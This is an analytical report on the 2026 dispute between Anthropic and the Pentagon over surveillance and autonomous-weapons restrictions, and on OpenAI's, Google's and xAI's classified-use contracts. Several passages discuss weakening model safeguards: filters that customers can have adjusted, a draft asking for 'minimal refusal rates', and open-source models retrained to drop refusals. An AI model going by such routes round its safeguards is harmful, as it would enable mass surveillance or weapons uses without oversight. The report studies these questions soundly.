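On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and Heck. Hegseth objected to a supplier holding "any veto power" over the Pentagon and, by Heck's undisputed account, said nothing about Anthropic's models being unsafe or open to tampering. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

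Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell repeated the demand in public. He said lifting the restrictions would keep Anthropic from "jeopardizing critical military operations", but did not explain what "all lawful purposes" would include, according to Fortune (2026).

Anthropic received new contract language before the deadline. Amodei told Michael, probably in an email of February 26, that the Pentagon's draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines". OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026) quotes Anthropic's public statement of February 26 that the compromise came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will". A draft could do this by, for example, banning mass surveillance but exempting whatever the Pentagon's lawyers had approved.

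In a public statement on February 26, Amodei wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. He argued that AI can undermine democratic values in "a narrow set of cases", and that some uses are beyond what the technology can do safely and reliably. He also called Hegseth's two threats "inherently contradictory", since one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security. The argument was good rhetoric, but the Pentagon could need Claude while distrusting Anthropic, and that was more or less its position.

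Michael responded on X that Amodei had a "God-complex" and wanted "to try to personally control the US Military". The talks continued into Friday, though in the podcast interview Michael remembered Anthropic "pulling out" that Thursday. By Friday, the main obstacle was bulk data about Americans.

Circlo reported that Pentagon officials asked Anthropic to delete wording about "analysis of bulk acquired data". Amodei told his staff that this wording addressed his main concern. According to another press account, Anthropic learned on Friday afternoon that the Pentagon still wanted to use Anthropic's AI on data that could include Americans' search histories, movements and credit card purchases. These reports largely reflect Anthropic's side, but Michael's later email supports them because he also treated bulk data as the last unsettled point.

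At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation a little over an hour later. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

### "Very close here"

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reopens Talks with Pentagon After AI Safety Feud* (2026) reported that Amodei and Michael were soon negotiating again. On March 2, Michael completed the memorandum that called Anthropic a "hostile party" and an "unacceptable" threat. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The next morning, Michael thanked Amodei for a quick draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

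Michael said he had removed the word "unlawful" from the section on bulk collection, which essentially restored Anthropic's wording from the night before. The only other change he required was to replace "only as permitted under" with "in accordance with". He said that the Pentagon had made "significant concessions" and that he was running out of time.

Removing "unlawful" was a real concession, because a ban on unlawful bulk collection would forbid only what the law already forbids. But the other change, from allowing bulk collection "only as permitted under" certain laws to requiring that it be "in accordance with" them, may have brought back part of the problem. For example, an intelligence agency might want to buy a year of phone locations from a data broker when no statute authorizes or bans the purchase. Under the first wording, Anthropic could argue that the agency needed a law permitting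 the purchase. Under the second, the agency could answer that it was not breaking any of those laws.

A court might not distinguish the two phrases so clearly. Much would depend on the rest of the clause, which Michael put in an attachment. It would also matter whether the clause covered analysis as well as collection, because a model can do a lot with records an agency already has.

Judge Lin found it difficult to reconcile Michael's email with his claim two days earlier that Anthropic was a hostile company. An explanation more favorable to the Pentagon is that Michael believed better terms would reduce the risk, since he had written that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law. However, better terms could not remove the "hidden biases or backdoors" he also warned about. He may have thought those dangers less likely than his memorandum implied.

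Any remaining chance of agreement shrank on March 4, when The Information published a memo that Amodei had sent to Anthropic's staff on February 27. In it, he dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's agreement as "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of "straight up lies". Government lawyers later used the memo against Anthropic in court, but nothing in the record suggests that Hegseth knew of it when he signed the designation.

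Amodei then took a more conciliatory tone. Fortune (2026) reported that he promised to keep supplying the Pentagon at nominal cost for as long as necessary and wrote that the two sides had "much more in common" than they had differences. They still did not reach an agreement.

### Wording, mistrust, publicity and politics

The evidence most strongly supports the explanation that the two sides disagreed over terms. The same two restrictions come up repeatedly in the emails. In its April order, which The Volokh Conspiracy reproduced, the D.C. Circuit described Anthropic's refusal as the "impetus" for the designation. Anthropic pointed out in its brief that the Pentagon had known about and accepted its restrictions for more than a year. The Pentagon then changed its policy, deciding that no supplier should have such restrictions.

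By March 4 the two sides disagreed on little of the wording, but the remaining gap concerned the use of bulk data that worried Amodei most. In his email, Michael asked for no further change on weapons, so the two sides had probably found wording on autonomous weapons that both could accept. This also suggests that the Pentagon was ready to sign something narrower than an unqualified "all lawful uses" clause, although Hegseth had said on February 27 that its position "has never wavered". With a few more days before the deadline, they might have reached a deal, but it is unclear whether Hegseth would have approved Michael's text or Amodei would have accepted the last change.

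Mistrust made it harder to agree on those last few words. A company that trusts its customer can accept a slightly vague clause, but Amodei suspected that the Pentagon would use any loophole. Michael interpreted what may have been an offer of flexibility as a claim to control operations. Each had some grounds for suspicion. In early March, Hornstein described the dispute as a mixture of principle and grudge. But mistrust does not explain how the disagreement began, since the Pentagon asked for "all lawful uses" months before anyone could have asked about the Maduro raid.

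The Pentagon blamed publicity. Michael wrote in his memorandum that Anthropic had used the talks for public relations and had become "increasingly hostile" through the press. Anthropic did have something to gain from a public stand, which according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had won Amodei support from his employees and could help the company recruit idealistic engineers before an expected stock market listing. But Pentagon officials were also attacking Anthropic in public, and this hostility didn't stop the talks, since Michael was trading drafts with Amodei six days after accusing him of a "God-complex". The publicity probably did more harm by making it embarrassing for either side to back down.

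Politics affected how officials talked about Anthropic. Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Hegseth mocked its "effective altruism", a reference to a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Amodei told his staff that the Pentagon disfavored Anthropic because the company had not supported Trump and had supported AI regulation. In the podcast interview, Michael complained that Anthropic had helped write President Biden's executive order on AI.

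The courts disagree about how much this hostility mattered to the penalties. Judge Lin found that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticizing the government. The D.C. Circuit's majority found that the Pentagon excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation. Neither finding settles why the talks failed. Political hostility may help explain why the failed negotiation led to a government-wide ban, but there is little evidence that it caused the failure itself. The Pentagon wanted the same clause from every supplier, and Michael kept negotiating after Trump's order. In April, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, a new Anthropic model.

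## What did OpenAI agree to, and how far do its terms go?

On February 27, 2026, hours after Hegseth announced the designation of Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement letting the Pentagon use its models on classified networks. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which OpenAI published the next day, lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. The first two are close to Anthropic's two restrictions, but OpenAI also accepted "all lawful purposes", a term Anthropic had refused.

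Critics objected that the surveillance terms were weak, and on March 2 OpenAI and the Pentagon added to them. *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) described the original agreement as "rushed", as did Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman wrote that OpenAI had been trying to calm the dispute but that the result "looked opportunistic and sloppy" (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). The procurement law specialist Tillipman attributed the amendment to public pressure (*Military AI Policy by Contract*, 2026). Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a user boycott had helped Claude reach first place in the App Store.

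### The wording before and after the amendment

The amendment left the earlier terms in place and added new ones.

| Subject | Agreement of February 27 | Amendment of March 2 |
|---|---|---|
| General use | The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, "operational requirements" and established safety protocols. | No published change |
| Autonomous weapons | The system may not "independently direct" them where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". AI in such weapons must pass rigorous testing under Directive 3000.09, "dtd 25 January 2023". | No published change |
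| Other high-stakes decisions | The system may not take over decisions that the same rules reserve for a person. | No published change |
| Surveillance | Intelligence work must comply with the Fourth Amendment, FISA and other named authorities. The Pentagon may not conduct "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information. | The Pentagon may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals. The Pentagon "understands" this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with personal data that it buys. |
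| Policing | The Pentagon may not use the system for domestic law enforcement, except as the Posse Comitatus Act, which limits military policing, and other laws permit. | No published change |
| Intelligence agencies | No published limit | OpenAI says agencies like the NSA would need a new agreement, but it has not published the wording. |

OpenAI has not released the whole contract. The public has not seen any definition of "surveillance", any procedure for disputes, or the terms that give OpenAI control of its safeguards. When The Intercept (2026) asked for specific contract language in March, a spokesperson sent links to Altman's earlier statements.

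The Intercept later sued for the records and obtained a version dated February 27. Its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that the government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section. The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright, so it is not a disinterested party, but the government made the redactions.

### The exception in the weapons clause

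OpenAI's red line on autonomous weapons has no exceptions, but its contract bars the Pentagon from using the system to direct such weapons only where a law or policy "requires human control". The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. The Pentagon could therefore argue that a weapon that has passed senior review does not require human control, so OpenAI's model may direct it.

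Howard and Versweyveld concluded in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) that the clause adds no significant limit to "all lawful purposes". They quote Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who said the only real restriction beyond obeying the law was obeying Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can change "whenever it wants". They also quote Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, who called everything after "all lawful use" in the published excerpt mostly "window dressing". Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, agreed with Gao's reading.

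The testing requirement has more substance. If the Pentagon connected an OpenAI model to a weapon without realistic trials, it would probably break both the contract and its own directive. But once the weapon had passed those trials, the requirement would no longer prevent its use.

### Can the Pentagon loosen the terms by changing its policies?

OpenAI says later changes to the relevant laws and policies can't change what the contract allows, because the contract refers to them "as they exist today". Katrina Mulligan, who leads its national security partnerships, wrote that the company intended "applicable law" to mean the law at signing. Her statement is evidence of OpenAI's intent, but a court would also consider the Pentagon's intent and the contract's wording.

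Howard and Versweyveld argue that a contract's reference to "lawful" use normally means the law in force when the contract is performed. They rely partly on *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911). In 1871, a railroad gave a couple free lifetime passes to settle an injury claim. After Congress banned free passes, the Supreme Court ruled that the couple could not enforce the promise. In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), which concerned agreements between regulators and savings banks, a promise to obey applicable rules also covered rules adopted later.

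These cases show that a contract can't shield someone from a stricter new law, but OpenAI's critics fear that the rules will become looser. In principle, the Pentagon could promise to keep following an old, stricter rule, just as Anthropic's customers promised to avoid some uses that the law allows.

Howard and Versweyveld's argument about drafting is more convincing. Lawyers can write a "freezing clause" to tie a contract to the law as it stood on a certain date, and OpenAI's published excerpts do not contain one. Howard and Versweyveld also doubt that a court would enforce such a clause against the US government.

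OpenAI's best evidence is that its contract cites Directive 3000.09 by date. If Hegseth dropped the testing requirement in the revision that President Trump ordered in June, OpenAI could argue that its contract still required the testing described in the 2023 version. Howard and Versweyveld would answer that the contract's sentence only describes the directive. OpenAI's case would be weaker if Hegseth changed the rules on human control, because the contract's ban on directing weapons refers to "Department policy" without a date.

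The essay *All Lawful Use* points out that the surveillance terms are based partly on statutes, which the Pentagon cannot change by itself. But the terms also refer to an executive order, which a president can change, and to the Pentagon's own directives.

### What "intentionally" leaves out

OpenAI's original agreement banned only "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans. The digital rights group EFF asked what the word meant "and according to whom", and compared it to the "weasel words" lawyers use to avoid accountability. An agency could plausibly say that any monitoring under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) or its own procedures was constrained.

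The amendment improves on the original terms, which might have allowed a military office to profile every adult in an American city using purchased phone records, if each step was lawful. Under the new terms, this appears to count as deliberate tracking of US persons with purchased data, which the Pentagon says it understands the contract to prohibit.

The terms are less clear when Americans are not the target. Jake Laperruque, a surveillance specialist at CDT writing in a personal capacity, cited US Special Operations Command's purchase of location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1 percent of those users were Americans, the military would have acquired data on nearly a million Americans, arguably without meaning to (Laperruque 2026, *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense*).

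An analyst could then search that data for particular Americans. Most people would call this surveillance, but according to Laperruque the government has long used the word only for collecting data, not for searching data it already has. OpenAI can make the good argument that the amendment also mentions the "use" of purchased data. The Pentagon could reply that such use is forbidden only when it amounts to "tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", none of which the published terms define.

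The opening words, "consistent with applicable laws", create another problem. Tillipman thinks they leave the Pentagon to interpret the ban, since the Pentagon applies those laws from day to day. If so, an agency could defend a disputed search by saying its lawyers had approved it. Anthropic had wanted a ban that applied whether or not the surveillance was legal.

The terms also protect only "U.S. persons and nationals", which would normally exclude foreign students and tourists in the United States. Other laws still give these people some protection.

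### Which agencies are covered?

OpenAI says the Pentagon has affirmed that its intelligence agencies, "like the NSA", will not use the company's services under this agreement. The exclusion probably also covers the Defense Intelligence Agency, which has bought Americans' location data. Laperruque called it "meaningful" but asked whether an excluded agency could have another military office run a task for it, or use the system through a joint task force.

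The exclusion would probably not cover Special Operations Command, which bought the prayer-app data, because it is a military command, not an intelligence agency. The surveillance terms would still apply to it. Under the February 27 document, OpenAI's engineers can work in "combatant commands", which include Special Operations Command.

Poulson reported in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that OpenAI's separate $3.5 million agreement with the command was active when the company announced the NSA exclusion. Paul Nakasone, an OpenAI board member, previously led the NSA and Cyber Command at the same time. The two organizations are legally distinct, so the agreement does not contradict the exclusion, but they work so closely together that the boundary may be hard to enforce.

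### Keeping the models in the cloud

OpenAI claims that its agreement has more safeguards than any earlier agreement for classified AI, including Anthropic's. The company bases this claim more on how it deploys the models than on the contract's wording.

OpenAI's models run only in the cloud, not on "edge devices" such as a computer aboard a drone. This should keep the military from building one into a weapon that must work without a connection. To move a model onto a drone, the Pentagon would presumably need a new agreement and OpenAI's technical help, so OpenAI would probably find out about the plan.

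OpenAI goes further and argues that its models cannot power a fully autonomous weapon because such a weapon would require edge deployment. But Directive 3000.09 defines autonomy by whether a person selects the target, not by where the software runs. A drone with a reliable data link could in principle receive its targets from a model in a distant data center. Delays and enemy jamming would make this impractical for many weapons, but not all.

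### OpenAI's control of its safeguards

OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its "safety stack", the technical safeguards that run with the model, including classifiers that flag harmful requests. It says it can update the classifiers and independently check whether anyone has crossed its red lines. Anthropic has no comparable way to see how the military uses Claude Gov.

If OpenAI's account is accurate, its technical controls are probably its best protection. Tillipman notes that such controls can prevent a prohibited use, while a contract usually provides a remedy only afterward. A classifier would still have trouble with a request that looks the same whether the people in the data are Americans or foreigners.

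It is also odd that the Pentagon accepted this arrangement, because Emil Michael had warned that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during a war, and OpenAI says it can change the filters on a system already in use. The Pentagon may have trusted OpenAI more, or OpenAI's control may be narrower than it sounds, in ways the redacted oversight section may explain.

Tillipman asked which term would prevail if a safeguard blocked a lawful request. Hegseth's January order against usage policy constraints suggests the Pentagon would want the model to comply. Altman told employees he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to keep working with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one rival, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. OpenAI's discretion over its safeguards may therefore depend on how much better its models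 are than a less restrictive competitor's.

### The draft with "minimal refusal rates"

Contract papers released in September suggest that the Pentagon wanted OpenAI to test and refine "Mission Models" for national security work with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a version of the contract with these terms. Another document, signed by both sides on February 6, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded contract with the same version number.

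OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the phrase, OpenAI rejected it, and the signed contract does not contain it. A government lawyer told The Intercept that the document was the signed version, withdrew that confirmation hours later, and eventually said the document was not final. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase was not in any active contract with OpenAI. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and nothing it received was marked as a draft.

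Both parties say the contract does not contain the phrase, and no direct evidence contradicts them. However, the government redacted all the text of the section with the same heading in the February 27 version, so outsiders cannot see what replaced the phrase.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, thought "minimal refusal" probably meant "little or no safeguards". The phrase could have had a milder meaning, since Anthropic also trained Claude Gov to refuse legitimate military work less often. A model could refuse very few requests and still refuse to help with mass surveillance.

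### OpenAI's staff inside the military

As a final safeguard, OpenAI says engineers with security clearances will help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop". According to The Intercept, the February 27 document allows OpenAI engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including theater-level commands.

An engineer working beside military users might notice a prohibited use that no classifier would recognize, such as a plan to connect the model to a weapon. But the document describes the engineers as helping government staff install and use the system. OpenAI has not explained whether the engineers can read users' requests or stop a task. The government also controls security clearances, and an employee who saw something troubling in classified work could not lawfully tell the public about it.

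Altman told staff, "You do not get to make operational decisions." He said the Pentagon would listen to OpenAI's technical advice but did not want its opinion on whether a military action was a good idea. So an engineer could warn that a model was too unreliable for a task, but would have less standing to object that the task was wrong.

### What happens if the Pentagon breaks the terms?

OpenAI says it could terminate the contract, though it does not expect to need to. Tillipman pointed out that termination comes after the prohibited use has happened. Termination may not be possible in wartime. According to a Washington Post report she cited, the administration would have used government powers to keep Claude if Anthropic had tried to withdraw it before a replacement was ready.

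In March, Tillipman could not tell what kind of contract OpenAI had signed. The papers The Intercept obtained indicate that it amended OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement, which was an "other transaction". Such agreements fall outside the Contract Disputes Act, which normally governs contractors' disputes with the government. OpenAI's remedies therefore depend largely on the terms it negotiated, which it has not published.

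In practice, the Pentagon would usually interpret the contract first. If its lawyers approved a search of Americans' data and OpenAI disagreed, the company could protest, try to block the search, or end the contract. Any ruling would probably come months or years later. OpenAI would also have to consider that the Pentagon had just tried to exclude a competitor over a disagreement about terms.

### "Safety theater"

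Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called the deal "80% safety theater" in a 1,600-word memo to more than 2,000 employees, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. He also called OpenAI's messaging "mendacious" (Fortune 2026). Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls OpenAI's Messaging Around Military Deal* quotes him as saying that OpenAI accepted the deal because it "cared about placating employees", while Anthropic cared about preventing abuse. Amodei apologized after the memo leaked, Fortune reported.

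Amodei wrote the memo within hours of OpenAI's announcement, before OpenAI had published its contract wording or negotiated the amendment. He knew what the Pentagon had offered Anthropic but much less about OpenAI's safeguards, and he was writing about a competitor on the day the government had turned against his company. His criticism fits the weapons clause well but is less fair to the amended surveillance terms, which address the purchased data he had worried about.

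OpenAI also criticized Anthropic's approach, writing in its February statement that other labs had reduced their models' safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies. This is partly true of Anthropic, which has no technical way to enforce its policy for Claude Gov. The approach OpenAI describes for itself relies more on technical control, but its contract concedes more to the Pentagon.

The two companies also disagreed about what the law already forbids. OpenAI said the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it, so the contract only had to make that explicit. Laperruque found this hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic's terms. If the Pentagon believed that all such surveillance was illegal, a separate ban would have made little difference to it.

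OpenAI publicly opposed designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk and said it had told officials so. Altman also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company (Fortune 2026), and OpenAI asked officials to try to resolve the dispute with Anthropic. OpenAI gave up little by doing this, since it already had its own agreement, but it was still publicly disagreeing with a new and powerful customer.

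OpenAI said publicly that it did not know why Anthropic had failed to reach a deal. But at a staff meeting on February 27, one of its national security officials said that Amodei had offended the Pentagon's leaders, partly through his blog posts, according to a source who spoke to Fortune.

### Changes since March

No later amendment appears to be public. OpenAI still displayed the original contract wording on its website in August 2026. In September, its spokesperson said the signed agreement reflected all three red lines, but the company again did not release the full text.

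Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that ChatGPT has since become available on GenAI.mil for unclassified work, after months of security testing. OpenAI had announced that deployment separately from the classified agreement, and it is unclear whether the March surveillance terms apply to it.

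## What terms did Google, xAI and other suppliers accept?

By May 1, 2026, xAI, OpenAI and Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use their models on classified networks for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic had not. OpenAI has published excerpts of its contract. Google's wording is public only through a leak, and xAI's is not public.

### xAI signs first

xAI had signed an agreement to put Grok on classified systems by February 23, when a defense official confirmed it to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). According to Axios, xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard. The company did not respond to requests for comment, and neither side has released the text. The evidence that the agreement exists is therefore much better than the evidence of what is in it. xAI may have negotiated some limits, but none have come to light.

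The timing was useful to the Pentagon because Claude was the only frontier model on its classified systems and Hegseth was due to meet Dario Amodei the next day. When Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns, the Pentagon already had one of those vendors under contract for classified work.

But the Pentagon could not easily replace Claude with Grok. Defense officials admitted to Axios that replacing Claude would be very difficult. After both xAI and OpenAI had signed, the blogger Zvi wrote in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that their models were not yet ready for classified networks.

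### Google's leaked wording

Google signed the deal on April 27, according to a person familiar with it cited in Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). A Pentagon official confirmed the agreement. Google said it had amended an existing contract and would provide access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to a model.

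The wording comes from The Information, a technology news site, which cited one person familiar with the matter. Reuters repeated the quotations in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post but could not verify them. The critics based their legal analysis on a few sentences, and the rest of the contract might change what those sentences mean.

According to these reports, the Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". Google and the Pentagon agree that the system is "not intended" and "should not be used" for "domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons ...". The agreement also "does not confer any right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

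The weapons wording is broader than OpenAI's because it also mentions target selection, while OpenAI's covers only the directing of autonomous weapons. But "appropriate human oversight" is as vague as the "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, pointed out that the phrase doesn't necessarily put a person between identifying a target and ordering fire, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*.

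The sentence is also ambiguous about surveillance. The words about human oversight might apply only to weapons, or also to mass surveillance. If they apply to both, the parties have not even agreed that supervised mass surveillance of Americans is undesirable.

In February, after an internal ethics review, Google had withdrawn from a $100 million Pentagon prize challenge to build voice-controlled drone swarms, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. A company can stay out of a project like this, but once it has supplied a general-purpose model for any lawful purpose, it has much less say over which projects use the model.

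### Promises, intentions and filters

Under a binding restriction, the customer promises not to do something. If the Pentagon breaks that promise, the supplier has a claim for breach of contract, even if the use was legal. Anthropic's two restrictions work this way. So does OpenAI's amended ban on intentional domestic surveillance, although its exceptions and undefined terms may leave the Pentagon a lot of discretion.

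Charlie Bullock of LawAI thinks Google's sentence on weapons and surveillance is a statement of shared intent, which only records what the parties expect or would prefer. "Should not", he wrote, "imposes no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon", whereas "shall not" would, according to Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*. Google probably could not sue over the sentence, but a court might use it to interpret an unclear term elsewhere in the contract, and officials might find it embarrassing to ignore.

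A duty to adjust filters binds the supplier instead of the customer. Bullock reads Google's duty as requiring it to remove any technical safeguard that prevents the Pentagon from doing something lawful. This reading goes slightly further than the reported wording, which requires Google to "help" with adjustments and might leave it some discretion over how to make them.

The Pentagon has a good reason to want suppliers to be required to adjust their filters on request, because a filter designed for the public will block a lot of ordinary military work. Anthropic also loosened Claude Gov at its customers' request, but it could refuse changes it disliked, whereas Google apparently had no such right if the use was lawful.

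Suppose an analyst at a military command asks a model to turn purchased phone records into profiles of every adult in an American city, and a filter blocks the request even though the Pentagon's lawyers consider the project legal.

- Under Anthropic's policy, the project would breach the contract whether or not a filter caught it.
- Under OpenAI's amended terms, it would probably be a breach too, and OpenAI says it could leave the filter in place.
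- Under Google's reported terms, it would probably not be a breach. The Pentagon could ask Google to adjust the filter, and if Google objected, the Pentagon could point to the sentence on vetoes.
- Under xAI's terms, nobody outside the two parties can say.

Anthropic had offered the Pentagon an almost identical sentence disclaiming any right to "control or veto" operational decisions, so Google did not give up anything there that Anthropic was determined to keep. But Anthropic's proposal would also have included two binding restrictions, whereas Google's agreement uses the words "should not".

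In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), Bullock said that OpenAI's contract seemed to give "some kind of contractual guarantee" against certain mass surveillance, and that Google's did not. Bullock cautioned that OpenAI's unpublished terms might undermine its assurances. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, called Google's agreement "strictly weaker" on the available evidence.

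### The four developers compared

Anthropic never signed new terms, so its column describes the usage policy that applied to Pentagon work in early 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of classified terms | In force before 2026 | February 27, amended March 2 | April 27 | By February 23 |
| Permitted uses | Whatever the policy does not exclude, including some intelligence work and offensive cyber operations | "All lawful purposes", with the limits below | "Any lawful government purpose" | "All lawful use", according to Axios |
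| Weapons wording | Binding ban on lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight | Binding, but bars directing autonomous weapons only where law or policy requires human control | Statement of intent, covering target selection | Unknown |
| Surveillance wording | Binding ban on mass surveillance of Americans | Binding ban on intentional domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" | Statement of intent | Unknown |
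| Technical safeguards | Refusals trained into the model; a monitor that cannot block requests | OpenAI says it has full discretion over its filters | Google must help adjust filters at the government's request | Unknown |
| Who decides a dispute | No known procedure; a prime contractor stands between the parties | No published procedure | No known procedure; Google has no veto over lawful operational decisions | Unknown |
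| Is the text public? | In part, through court papers | Excerpts, and a heavily redacted copy | No; the press has quoted a few sentences | No |

The last row limits what we can conclude from the others. The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of contract papers on the four companies through a lawsuit, but as of September, OpenAI's was the only document on classified networks among them. The Intercept was still waiting for the government to release the other companies' equivalents.

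### Eight companies on May 1

Four days after Google signed, the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and it added Oracle a few hours later. SpaceX was included because it had absorbed xAI. According to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the companies will deploy their AI "for lawful operational use" on networks rated Impact Level 6, for secret data, and Impact Level 7, for the most highly classified systems.

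Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) paraphrased a Pentagon spokesperson as saying that some of the eight companies were already on contract and others were "still finalizing the details". The announcement gave no payments or delivery dates and quoted no contract language. Oracle's press release (2026) used the phrase "for lawful use" and mentioned no restrictions in describing the agreement.

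These companies provide different services, so the same phrase may mean different things in their contracts. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle run data centers and offer AI products. If a cloud company agrees that the Pentagon may use its service for anything lawful, that does not necessarily cancel the usage policy of another developer whose model it hosts. Amazon, for example, was hosting Claude for the military under Anthropic's terms.

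Emil Michael said the new suppliers also included makers of open-source models, which was a first for the Pentagon. A customer that has a copy of such a model can usually retrain it to remove its refusals without the developer's permission. A developer that publishes its model has therefore largely given up technical control already, so it concedes little more by accepting "lawful operational use".

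Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon made the agreements because it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", and the one partner had not wanted to work with the Pentagon "in the way we wanted to work with them". Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser now at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop (*DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, 2026) that the move was "long overdue" because staff who can compare several models' answers will learn where each one is weak.

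In a letter to Hegseth on July 6, Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had disclosed almost nothing about its contracts with eight companies except the words "lawful operational use". The senator asked for the full text of all eight contracts and whether their terms were identical. She also asked whether the Pentagon had offered any of the companies terms that it had refused to offer Anthropic, and why it had chosen Reflection, a startup backed by NVIDIA that had not yet released a model. The Pentagon does not appear to have answered publicly.

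### Staff protests and what management answered

Some Google employees had tried to stop the company from signing. The Decoder reported that during the Anthropic dispute, more than 900 publicly called on Google to support Anthropic's red lines. They probably did so in the open letter that OpenAI employees also signed. Over 100 wrote to Jeff Dean, chief scientist of Google DeepMind (the company's main AI laboratory) and Google Research, urging him to refuse any military deal that crossed those lines.

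Employees of Google and OpenAI also supported Anthropic in court with an amicus brief, a filing by people who want to influence a case but are not parties to it. Dean, a very senior Google scientist, signed one, according to Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. He had already written publicly that mass surveillance violates the Fourth Amendment. His signature did not commit Google to anything. A company could also oppose the government's treatment of Anthropic and still accept "any lawful use", as OpenAI did.

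On the day Google signed, more than 600 employees sent its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, a letter asking him to "reject any classified workloads". By early May it had about 1,000 signatures. The employees argued that Google could not know how the military used its AI on a classified network, so no contract term could guarantee that the company was not involved in serious harm. Their position was more radical than that of Anthropic, which had been on classified networks for over a year, and in some ways more consistent, because Anthropic could not see what its military users were doing either.

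In a staff newsletter on the day of the signing, Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, wrote that the company supported "the consensus that has emerged in the field regarding lawful use of AI", but he did not mention that a deal was coming. A DeepMind researcher told Transformer that senior managers had repeatedly insisted Google would not give in to the Pentagon's demands, and employees learned of the agreement from the news.

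Afterward, a company memo told staff that Google "proudly" works with the US military. A spokesperson said Google was part of "a broad consortium" of AI and cloud companies supporting national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). In Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), a spokesperson restated the company's commitment to the "consensus" against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate oversight. None of these statements answered the objection that the contract's wording does not bind the Pentagon.

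Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist, spent two months trying to prevent the deal. He drafted proposed red lines and oversight rules for government contracts and had experts in military and surveillance law review them. He says Google never evaluated the proposal. He also says Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, insisted Google's AI principles "haven't changed". The version Google adopted in February 2025 had already dropped the promise not to build weapons, though it may not have changed since.

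Turner has since left. So has a Google director who said in June that management had "lost its moral compass", according to *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026). *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned in October over Google's contracts with the US and Israeli militaries. She objected to helping the military at all, so stronger contract wording would probably not have kept her. The BBC reported that other staff had left or were preparing to, according to *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026).

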